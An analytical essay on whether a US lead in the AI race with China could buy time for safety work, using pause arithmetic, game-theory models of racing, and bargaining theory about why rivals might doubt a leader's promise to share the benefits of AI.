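A modest lead could become a very large one within a year if the leader progresses much faster than its rival. The lead can be measured in months of progress at the rival's present pace. Suppose the leader is six months ahead by this measure and progresses three times as fast as its rival. Over the next six months, the leader makes 18 months' worth of progress and the rival makes six, so the lead grows by 12 months, to 18.

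Suppose the leader stops with a six-month lead and the rival starts moving three times as fast. The rival would catch up in two months. A government that had announced a six-month safety programme would lose its lead a third of the way through.

The leader could slow down instead of stopping. The table shows how long a six-month lead lasts in each case, with speeds given relative to the rival's original pace.

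| | Rival keeps its original pace | Rival moves at triple speed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops | 6 months | 2 months |
| Leader continues at half the rival's original pace | 12 months | 2.4 months |

Slowing down doubles the time if the rival doesn't accelerate, but it barely helps if the rival does. The rival's future speed therefore matters at least as much as the size of the lead. The leader would also want to keep some of its lead at the end. If it insisted on staying three months ahead, it could pause for only one month against a rival moving at triple speed.

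The two calculations about triple speed can both apply to the same race. Suppose the leader triples its pace because its AI becomes good enough to do research. Its rival reaches the same level six months later and also triples its pace. By then the leader is ahead by 18 months of progress at the original pace. If the leader stops then, the rival catches up in 18 ÷ 3 = 6 months. The rival would also have needed six months to catch up if the leader had stopped at the beginning.

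In this example, racing on gave the leader no extra time, but it did give the leader better AI to use during the pause. That AI might be a much better safety researcher, as Aschenbrenner and Marsh hope, but it might also be harder to control. A leader that uses its AI to race ahead before pausing is betting that the gain in safety research will outweigh the added difficulty of control.

The result changes if the rival can't repeat the leader's acceleration. If a shortage of chips held it to one and a half times its original pace, it would need 12 months to make up 18 months of progress at that original pace. This is probably the best argument for including export controls in a lead-then-share strategy. They may do little to stop China from training a model as good as the American one from a few months earlier, but they could stop it from running enough AI researchers to accelerate as the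 leader did.

On current figures, the lead is small. If the United States stopped improving its models now, with a three-month lead, and China's models improved as fast as American models had been improving, the lead would last three months. If China moved twice as fast, it would last six weeks.

Every leading American company would also have to stop at the same time. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Google's best model tied with one of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, just behind two others from Anthropic and OpenAI. With companies this close, only an agreement among them or a government order would let the country use its lead to work on safety.

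### Knowing how far ahead you are

These calculations assume that the leader knows the size of its lead. Raschka's dates are for public releases, and he warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real gap is the public gap, plus the time American companies hold their models back, minus the time Chinese companies do. With a public gap of three months, if American companies wait four months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one, the real gap is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. If those waits are reversed, the real gap is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0 months.

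American officials could find out how long their own companies wait before releasing their models, but they would need spies or guesswork for Chinese companies. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed, so the open-weight figures may become a worse guide to what China can do.

Tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". These capabilities would show whether a leader is about to pull away.

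Even people inside the leading companies disagree about where they stand. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

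Companies could publish more about their AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a curve of their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan discusses publishing these curves as a way for companies to pace themselves, but it could also help rivals compare their positions. The curves would not show any advantage from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which companies teach models to write code and solve scientific problems.

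A leader that wants to bargain has to convince its rival that catching up is unlikely, but the most convincing evidence may also help the rival catch up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explaining that it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. Officials in Beijing who read the published version learn that Anthropic thinks it is ahead, but they can't check by how much.

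If American officials underestimate their lead, they might rush out a model that they had time to test. If they overestimate it, they might pause for longer than their lead allows, or make China an offer that it has no reason to accept. A government that planned its pause around the worst plausible case would have to assume that China's best unreleased model is several months ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. With a public gap of three months, that assumption might leave no time for a pause.

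## Whether seeking a lead makes the race more dangerous

A government that found its lead too short for a pause would probably try to lengthen it. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic think this would make the race safer, because a country that is clearly ahead has less need to cut corners. Critics think the effort to get ahead makes everyone cut corners. Both could be right, since having a long lead may be safe even if trying to get one is dangerous.

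### Why a team that is far ahead can afford caution

The best-known model of an AI race supports Aschenbrenner and Anthropic. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing disaster for everyone.

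A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its closest follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The follower holds back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which is true when s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety to Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

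With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead cuts the risk to 60%, and so does halving the enmity. A larger lead therefore makes the leader safer, but seeking one may not, because it can also increase enmity. Suppose chip controls and talk of victory doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The risk would be 50% before and after. In this model, seeking a lead reduces the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than the enmity.

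The model can't show which would increase more, because it assigns the teams' capabilities at random. No team in it works to get ahead or reacts to a rival that does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also point out that the model leaves out countries' reasons for investing in AI. The modeled race ends when one team wins, so the model doesn't cover disasters that a careless follower could cause later.

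The number of teams also affects the risk. At an enmity of 1, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. The leader is more careful the further it is ahead of its nearest rival, which for a top American company is usually another American company, not a Chinese one.

With two teams and the same numbers, the risk is 75% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is higher on average if every team knows all the capabilities, because a leader that can see a close rival takes more risks. A leader may make the race safer by proving it is far ahead, but could make it more dangerous by revealing a narrow lead.

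### Tegmark's suicide race

Tegmark's October 2024 essay on the "entente delusion" is a direct reply to Amodei. He argues that if democracies scale up quickly to win, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will then skimp on safety to finish first.

He also thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. When he wrote, forecasts for AGI had shortened from decades to a few years, and alignment was proving harder than many researchers had expected. He says most alignment work at the time trained models not to say harmful things, which doesn't stop them from wanting harmful things. He compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

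Tegmark concludes that this is a "suicide race". In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. He wants each country to allow only "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Companies would have to show that their systems met safety standards before releasing them, as drug companies do.

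Tegmark's argument depends heavily on the premise that superintelligence will be hard to control. If control turns out to be fairly easy, someone could win the race after all. Aschenbrenner agrees that nobody can yet control superintelligence, but he expects a lead of a year or two to provide enough time to learn how. So they disagree mainly about how long that work would take and whether a leader would stop to do it. Tegmark's argument is much stronger against a three-month lead than against a two-year lead.

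He is less convincing on what China would do if the United States held back. In replies to readers, he says each government would ban uncontrollable AI at home out of self-interest once it understood the danger, and would then want to stop everyone else from building it. That may be true of a government that thinks disaster is nearly certain, but one that puts the risk at 10% might still prefer that risk to the risk of losing the race.

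### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing is extremely dangerous if two beliefs its supporters already hold are true. The beliefs are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. The paper takes no position on how hard superintelligence would be to control.

One danger is that a rival attacks before it loses its nuclear deterrent. Another is losing control of the AI. An advantage is decisive only if AI improves so fast that nobody can catch up, and at that speed safety methods may stop working before researchers can replace them. A third danger is that, if the United States succeeds, whoever controls a system that can defeat foreign armies could also use it to take power at home, ending the democracy the race was meant to protect.

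This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who holds both beliefs. It applies less to someone who only wants to keep America's lead in chips, since Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But the Chinese government may not see the difference.

Supporters of racing often call it regrettable but unavoidable, because each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this invented example, the American payoff comes first.

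| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| United States races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States races either way, and so does China, so each gets 1 instead of the 10 it would get if both held back.

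Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, and give these payoffs.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the value of racing alone changes, from 12 to 2, because the winner may face a war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Each country now wants to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will race. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too, so inspections could be useful even if they missed a lot.

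Fear can still start a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the government thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of its own, it will go ahead. But if a treaty cut the chance of China building one to 5%, the same government would hold back.

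### What decides which game it is

Abraham and colleagues, at RAND, work out when each game applies. Two identical countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from accidents, misuse or war. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a less than even chance, x, of finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and works like a trust dilemma if it is less.

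Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.2 and c is 12. The left-hand side is 0.3 × 60 = 18, so both countries accelerate. Now suppose the winner will share enough to raise B to 70. The left-hand side falls to 9, and both can safely keep to the normal pace if each trusts the other to do so. This is a good theoretical argument for the sharing part of a lead-then-share strategy, but the promise to share has to be credible before the race ends. Talk of an "eternal 1991" strengthens the incentive to accelerate, because it lowers what China expects to get if it comes second.

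Restraint is also easier when AGI seems far off. In a version with repeated rounds, countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. If A, B, x and c keep their values from before any sharing, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable when steady development is worth at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, steady development has to be worth at least 6 more.

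Because the two countries are identical, this model can't show the effect of a lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country can be ahead. Each country either races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which means taking full precautions. A country that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the loser gets nothing and small differences in capability matter a lot. The leader in the last column has an 88% chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

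| How bad a catastrophe is, if a safe win is worth 1 | Evenly matched countries | One country well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

A lead can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. If both governments think a catastrophe would be very bad, a lead removes the need for trust, because the leader pauses anyway and the follower has too little chance of winning to justify the risk. If they are less worried, the follower sees the leader's pause as an opportunity, because it raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 6%. That is higher than the zero risk evenly matched countries would face if they trusted each other and paused, but lower than the 15%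 they would face if they didn't.

These results assume that both governments agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and they also depend on what each side can do. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Both choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

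### What the chip controls did to China's effort

The American chip controls offer some evidence, because they are the part of the strategy that Washington has tried. They began in October 2022 and have made computing power harder for Chinese companies to get. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

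The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to adapt. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American rules by slowing the connections between them. Its engineers wrote their software to work around the slow connections. The Chinese government also spent more, setting up a third national chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. In 2025, officials told developers not to buy American chips, which sacrificed computing power in the short term but created customers for Huawei.

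However, China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls. Its first national chip fund dates from 2014 and its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan from 2015, so some of the later spending would have happened anyway. It is also hard to compare Chinese AI before and after the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after they began, and ChatGPT alone would have made Chinese companies try much harder.

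The controls probably both slowed Chinese developers and pushed them towards self-reliance. In chips, the slowing has mattered more than the push so far, since Huawei remains years behind Nvidia, but the number of months by which Chinese models trail hasn't grown.

This evidence is about effort, though, and doesn't settle the dispute about danger. A company that is short of chips might skip safety tests to save computing power, which would make the controls harmful. Or it might reach dangerous capabilities later, when people know more about safety. Anthropic's finding that few Chinese labs publish safety tests doesn't help much, because it can't show what those labs would have done with more chips.

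### Are the leaders more careful?

Not everyone who has worked at the leading AI companies thinks those companies are taking their time, as they should be if a lead makes its holder careful. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Two months earlier, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat, including more military work by companies that once largely prohibited it.

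On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made a similar charge against Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also says that Anthropic has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and has quietly weakened its safety pledges. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers point to the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The statement came out the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion.

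Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. Amodei's usual defence is that no company can slow the race by itself. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter had earlier described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments further. That cycle would continue even if Amodei's defence were true of every company in it.

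The signatures show that many people distrust Anthropic, but for different reasons. The signatories include Tegmark, people who run other AI companies, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for faster AI development. Nobody disputes that Anthropic both warns about self-improving AI and works on it. They disagree about whether OpenAI and Google would have gone more slowly without Anthropic, and no statement can settle that. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an extra team always adds risk when capabilities are public. But every team in the model has the same motives, whereas Anthropic justifies its existence by arguing that its motives are different.

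Anthropic's conduct with Mythos is more informative, though it is only one case. Limiting who could use the model probably cost the company some revenue, yet by METR's estimate its progress has sped up. It was careful about releasing Mythos but didn't slow down its work on later models. A defender could say that its lead was too short to let it slow down and that a longer one would have made it more careful, but nobody can test this until someone has a longer lead.

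The Manhattan Project is an older example of a leader whose rival dropped out. The United States started the project because it feared a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the German threat had gone. The project continued, in part because the United States was still at war with Japan. A country that was well ahead in AI could probably also find a new reason to continue after its rival dropped out.

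## Why a promise to share is hard to believe

Rivals have less reason to race if they believe the winner will share. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why rivals might doubt a promise to share even if it is sincere.

### Why states fight when both would prefer a bargain

War destroys lives and property, so there is nearly always some way of dividing the thing in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders might not settle on one. The first is that each side may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and have a reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides may see a good bargain, but one of them would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority could stop it.

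Fearon applies this problem to a state that is growing stronger. The rising state can offer generous terms now, but once it is stronger it will demand better ones and its rival will have to accept them. The rival foresees this and may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would never push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

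In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, whether or not it expects an invasion. For China, that peace might mean American terms on Taiwan, trade or censorship. This fear arises in his model although both sides understand each other perfectly and want to avoid war. It would remain even if an American president convinced Beijing that the United States had no wish for conquest, because governments usually drive a harder bargain when they can.

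*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that even when a prize can't be divided, the obstacle to a settlement is commitment. It is therefore a mistake to blame the winner-takes-all nature of superintelligence, as people sometimes do. Suppose two equally strong states fight over an indivisible prize worth 100, and the war destroys a fifth of its value. Each can expect 40. Both would do better to toss a coin for it, since each could then expect 50, but the loser of the toss could still go to war.

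In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe the AI version of the coin toss. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them wins the race will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should like this agreement, since a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of everything. But the winner, once it has superintelligence, no longer has an incentive to share.

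### A worked example

Suppose an AI leader and its rival are dividing benefits worth 10, with 1 available now and 9 in the future. They are evenly matched today, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 2. If the rival fights now, it has an even chance of winning all 10, so its expected payoff is 5 − 2 = 3.

If the rival waits, the leader pulls far ahead and the rival's chance of winning a war drops to 5%. Fighting over the future would then gain the rival only 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, much less than it would lose by fighting. Since the rival could no longer credibly threaten to fight, the leader would give it nothing later. The most the leader can offer the rival for waiting is the whole of the present, which is worth 1. Fighting now is worth 3 to the rival, so it fights.

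This leaves both sides worse off. A lasting split of 6 for the leader and 4 for the rival would give each more than the 3 it can expect from war. The leader might sign such a deal sincerely, but at least 3 of the rival's 4 would have to come later, when the leader would no longer need the rival's consent. To keep the peace, the leader would also have to give the rival something worth 2 that the leader couldn't take back.

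The next table varies the rival's later chance of winning. These numbers fit Fearon's model if each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the year before, so a loss of 2 from a war now counts as 1.8 if the war happens a year later.

| Rival's later chance of winning | What it can get later by threatening war | Total if it waits | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 − 1.8 = 2.7 | 3.7 | Accepts the bargain |
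| 45% | 4.05 − 1.8 = 2.25 | 3.25 | Accepts the bargain |
| 40% | 3.6 − 1.8 = 1.8 | 2.8 | Fights |
| 5% | Nothing | 1 | Fights |

The turning point is about 42%. A fall of eight percentage points is enough to break the bargain, so in this example it can fail even when the leader is far from a decisive strategic advantage.

The result also depends on the cost of war. If fighting now cost the rival 4 instead of 2, it could expect only 1 from fighting, which is no better than waiting. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more, so whether China would attack is a separate question. Even if China would never attack, it matters whether China believes the promise, because a promise it doesn't believe gives it no reason to stop racing.

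### Why speed matters

The same fall in power does less harm if it is gradual. Suppose the rival's chance of winning dropped from 50% to 5% at seven percentage points a year. In this model, the rival would never have a reason to fight. The leader would have to give it most of each year's benefits for the first four years, starting with 93%, and would do so because the rival could still hurt it. The rival would end up just as weak, but it would have received substantial benefits by then.

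AI could shift power much faster than that. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is about war between people and AI systems, but his reasons for expecting sudden shifts apply to countries too. AI systems sometimes gain new abilities abruptly as developers train them with more compute, and systems that improve AI could make progress compound. A fast shift also leaves the weaker side less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. But *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation on models of this kind, finds that relatively slow shifts can also cause war if they persist.

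A bargain has a better chance in Powell's version of the theory. Fearon assumes that the rising state will later dictate terms that leave its rival as little as possible. Powell works out the most that the rising state could credibly promise, which is everything except what it could gain by fighting. If the rival in the example has a 5% chance of winning a later war, the leader could expect to win 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 by force. If the leader would still lose 1.8 from the war itself, fighting is worth 6.75 to it, and it could credibly leave the rival as much as 9 − 6.75 = 2.25. Adding the whole of the present, worth 1, would give the rival 3.25, so a bargain is possible.

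But a dominant leader might be able to fight with almost no losses. Fighting would then be worth the full 8.55 to the leader, who could credibly promise the rival only 0.45, so the bargain would fail. Powell's rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war, which here is 4. The value of fighting to the leader rises from 3 to 6.75 if war still brings heavy losses, a shift of 3.75, and from 3 to 8.55 if it brings none, a shift of 5.55. Weapons that let the leader win without serious losses would therefore undermine the promise much more than wealth or better models alone.

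### When nobody can punish the leader

Governments usually support their promises with treaties, inspections, agreed penalties and a record of keeping earlier promises. A country that breaks its word can lose trade, allies and military cooperation. All of this depends on other countries being able to punish it, which by definition they couldn't do to a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Inspectors might still report that the leader had stopped sharing, but other countries couldn't force it to resume.

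In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use such an advantage to threaten their survival. A promise has to survive both of the changes they distinguish. The first is a power shift, which makes the penalties that restrain a country today too small to matter later. The second is a "type shift", in which the country's aims change, perhaps because new people take office or because the same people want more once they can have it.

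*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Fearon, like Delaney, doubts that AI could easily defeat a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, China could still punish an attack, but it wouldn't start a nuclear war if the United States cut China's share of AI revenue from 10% to 2%. A secure deterrent would therefore make Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference much easier to believe than his promise of benefits.

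Patell and Guest also point out that a real rival would be uncertain. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would abuse one. It might also expect any American advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise would only have to last until China caught up.

Doubts like these can prevent a war in the example above. Suppose the rival thinks the leader may come to dominate and give it nothing, but that otherwise the two will stay evenly matched and the rival will get 2.7 later. If the leader gives the rival all of the present, the rival prefers waiting to war as long as it puts the chance of domination below about 26%. If it thinks each of Patell and Guest's three conditions is 60% likely and independent of the others, it puts the chance of all three at 22% and waits.

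The uncertainty may not last, though. As AI improved, China could become 90% sure that a decisive advantage was possible and 90% sure that the United States was about to get one. The chance would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 49%, and the rival in the example would fight unless the leader could make its promise much more believable.

### Reasons the leader might keep its word

The model assumes that the leader will take whatever it can get, but real governments sometimes keep promises they could safely break, and some leaders would share because they thought it was right. A rival might trust a particular president who had kept difficult promises before, but it could rely on a leader's values for a few years at most, and the benefits would be due over decades, under presidents not yet elected. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement that the Obama administration had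 made with Iran three years earlier, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. The people who controlled the AI might also resist sharing power with other Americans. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to accept limits on power more readily before they know who will have it.

Domestic law lasts longer than a president, but it gives a rival little protection if a later government wants to back out. A president can withdraw from a treaty, as in 2001, when the United States gave notice that it was leaving its 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defences. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia was too weak to do much about it. A later Congress could also repeal a law that promised China money or technology, or refuse to fund it.

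The law on using force has large gaps too. American presidents must report military action to Congress within 48 hours and end it within 60 days unless Congress approves. But in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya didn't count as "hostilities", so the deadline didn't apply. Patell and Guest discuss a proposed reform that applied only when members of the armed forces fought for more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. If the operation were covert, the president could notify only eight senior members of Congress. Laws could delay a betrayal and perhaps give China some warning, but China couldn't count on them to prevent one.

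The leading country might instead keep its word to protect its reputation. This works well between countries that will need each other again. Fearon compares states that could destroy each other to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. They can't rely on the threat of future retaliation to keep the peace, because whoever was shot would be dead. China likewise couldn't rely on that threat if the United States could disarm it all at once.

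Other countries would still notice if the United States broke its promise, and some American leaders would rather be admired than feared. Patell and Guest expect these concerns to restrain the United States a little, but probably not enough on their own to make a promise credible. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain by it.

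Libya is a discouraging precedent. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels to overthrow him. NATO's stated purpose was to protect civilians, and many people thought the intervention was justified, but North Korea soon cited it as a reason never to disarm. Chinese officials can draw the same lesson. An AI leader's concern for its reputation protects a rival most while the leader still needs partners, but the rival also has other ways to protect itself then.

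### Whether abundance would make sharing cheap

Advanced AI might make the leader so rich that it had little reason to break its promise. If the American economy became 100 times larger, 1% of it would equal everything the country produces now. Even a government that cared only slightly about the welfare or goodwill of the Chinese people might give them that much. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that scarcity could largely disappear as a source of conflict, but they also cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI can't end scarcity.

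The argument is fairly strong for things people want in fixed amounts. A Chinese family that has excellent medical care and plenty of money may not mind that Americans have 99 times as much. But governments also care about relative power. Having 1% of a vast economy wouldn't let China match American armed forces, and no amount of wealth would let both sides control Taiwan. China would also compare its 1% with the chance of winning the race and having the other 99% itself.

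Giving something can be politically difficult even when it is cheap. Foreign aid took only about 1% of the American federal budget, but the Trump administration dismantled the country's main aid agency in 2025. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes a related problem, which is that countries face great pressure in a pandemic to break agreements to share supplies. Early in 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 vaccine doses to Australia. An AI leader in a crisis might likewise decide that its own hospitals or armed forces needed all its computing power, even if it expected to have plenty within a year.

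Abundance also weakens the penalties for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest observe that a sum that looks very large today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI. A $1 trillion deposit that the United States would lose by breaking its word would be about 3% of its present economy, but about 0.03% of an economy 100 times larger. A rival could reasonably expect some generosity from a very rich leader, such as cheap medicines, but it couldn't rely on a particular share or on getting anything that would change the balance of power.

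### Why generous gestures prove little

In Patell and Guest's models, a leader can't prove that it means to share by doing something expensive now, because a leader that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would do the same. The leader planning to dominate has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack, because it expects to end up with more. If the United States spent $10 billion on AI for Chinese hospitals next year, China would learn only that the United States wanted to keep the peace for now, which would be true of either kind of leader.

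So early benefits are a weaker test of good faith than they seem. Successful small exchanges can show that the two governments are able to carry out a deal, and may build lasting habits and relationships, but they don't show what the leader will do once it no longer needs the other side. Only steps that would make a later betrayal impossible or harmful to the leader can show that, and they are harder to design.

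### When the recipient breaks the bargain

The leader has to trust its rival too. China could accept money, chips or access to American models, use them to improve its own AI, and then resume racing. North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States shows how both sides can end up feeling cheated. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing a bomb made with enriched uranium instead. The agreement collapsed, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

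The danger is greater if what the leader shares makes the other side more powerful. Fearon describes how Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union invaded, and the two countries fought a costly war that both would have preferred to avoid. American officials could see advanced chips similarly, because each shipment would strengthen China's position in the next negotiation and China couldn't credibly promise not to use that strength.

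This means the leader has to give more to get a deal. In the worked example, the leader could keep the peace by adding something irrevocable worth 2. But suppose the rival can keep the gift whatever happens and still fight over the remaining 8. It would expect 2 + 4 − 2 = 4 from fighting, compared with 3 from keeping the peace. The leader would have to give it 4 to remove its reason to attack. If the gift also improved the rival's chance of winning, even 4 wouldn't be enough.

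A standing offer to pay countries to stop racing could also persuade some countries to start racing, or to race harder first so that they have more to give up. China, for example, might build a larger AI programme than it wanted because it expected to trade part of it away.

The leader could protect itself by sharing in stages and stopping if China resumed racing. This would give China a reason to keep its side of the deal. But once the leader was far enough ahead, it could stop sharing even if China had done everything it promised.

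## Whether rivals would strike before the lead is decisive

A rival that expects the leader to eventually stop sharing may decide to act while it still can. In the bargaining model, the rival's only alternative to a deal is war, but China would have many other options, most of which would harm it less than war.

### What a trailing country can do

China could let the United States develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Karl Mueller discusses this possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Chinese leaders might expect to copy American AGI and then make better use of it. If so, they would have good reason to spy on American laboratories but no reason to destroy them, because China would be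 relying on their research.

If Chinese leaders feared for their nuclear deterrent, they could strengthen it instead of striking American AI projects. James Fearon, in the same collection, lists methods that need no advanced AI, such as adding decoys or choosing missiles' paths at random. A desperate government might even hide small nuclear weapons inside its rival's territory. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. These measures are risky, but much less risky than a war. New weapons take years to build, though, so this option works better when power shifts slowly than when it shifts suddenly.

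Sabotage is faster. Delaney ranks the attacks by severity, starting with cyberattacks on data centres and their training runs. Chinese agents could also pay American criminals to cut a data centre's cables or damage its power supply. The more severe attacks are the assassination of leading researchers, missile strikes with conventional warheads, and finally nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. China might also make the US military afraid to use an American model just by claiming to have hidden malicious code in it.

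The mildest attacks are the hardest to deter. Investigators may never prove who cut a cable, and a threat to start a major war over a cut cable isn't believable. Mueller and two colleagues have compared the trailing country to a chess player who would trade a rook for a queen. If each side wrecked one of the other's best data centres, the United States would lose more, so a threat to retaliate in kind might not deter China.

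### What Chinese leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine what might tempt states to start an open war over AGI and conclude that the probability is low in absolute terms. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes their account of when the risk is highest. Leaders would have to expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power, and the danger is greater if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last.

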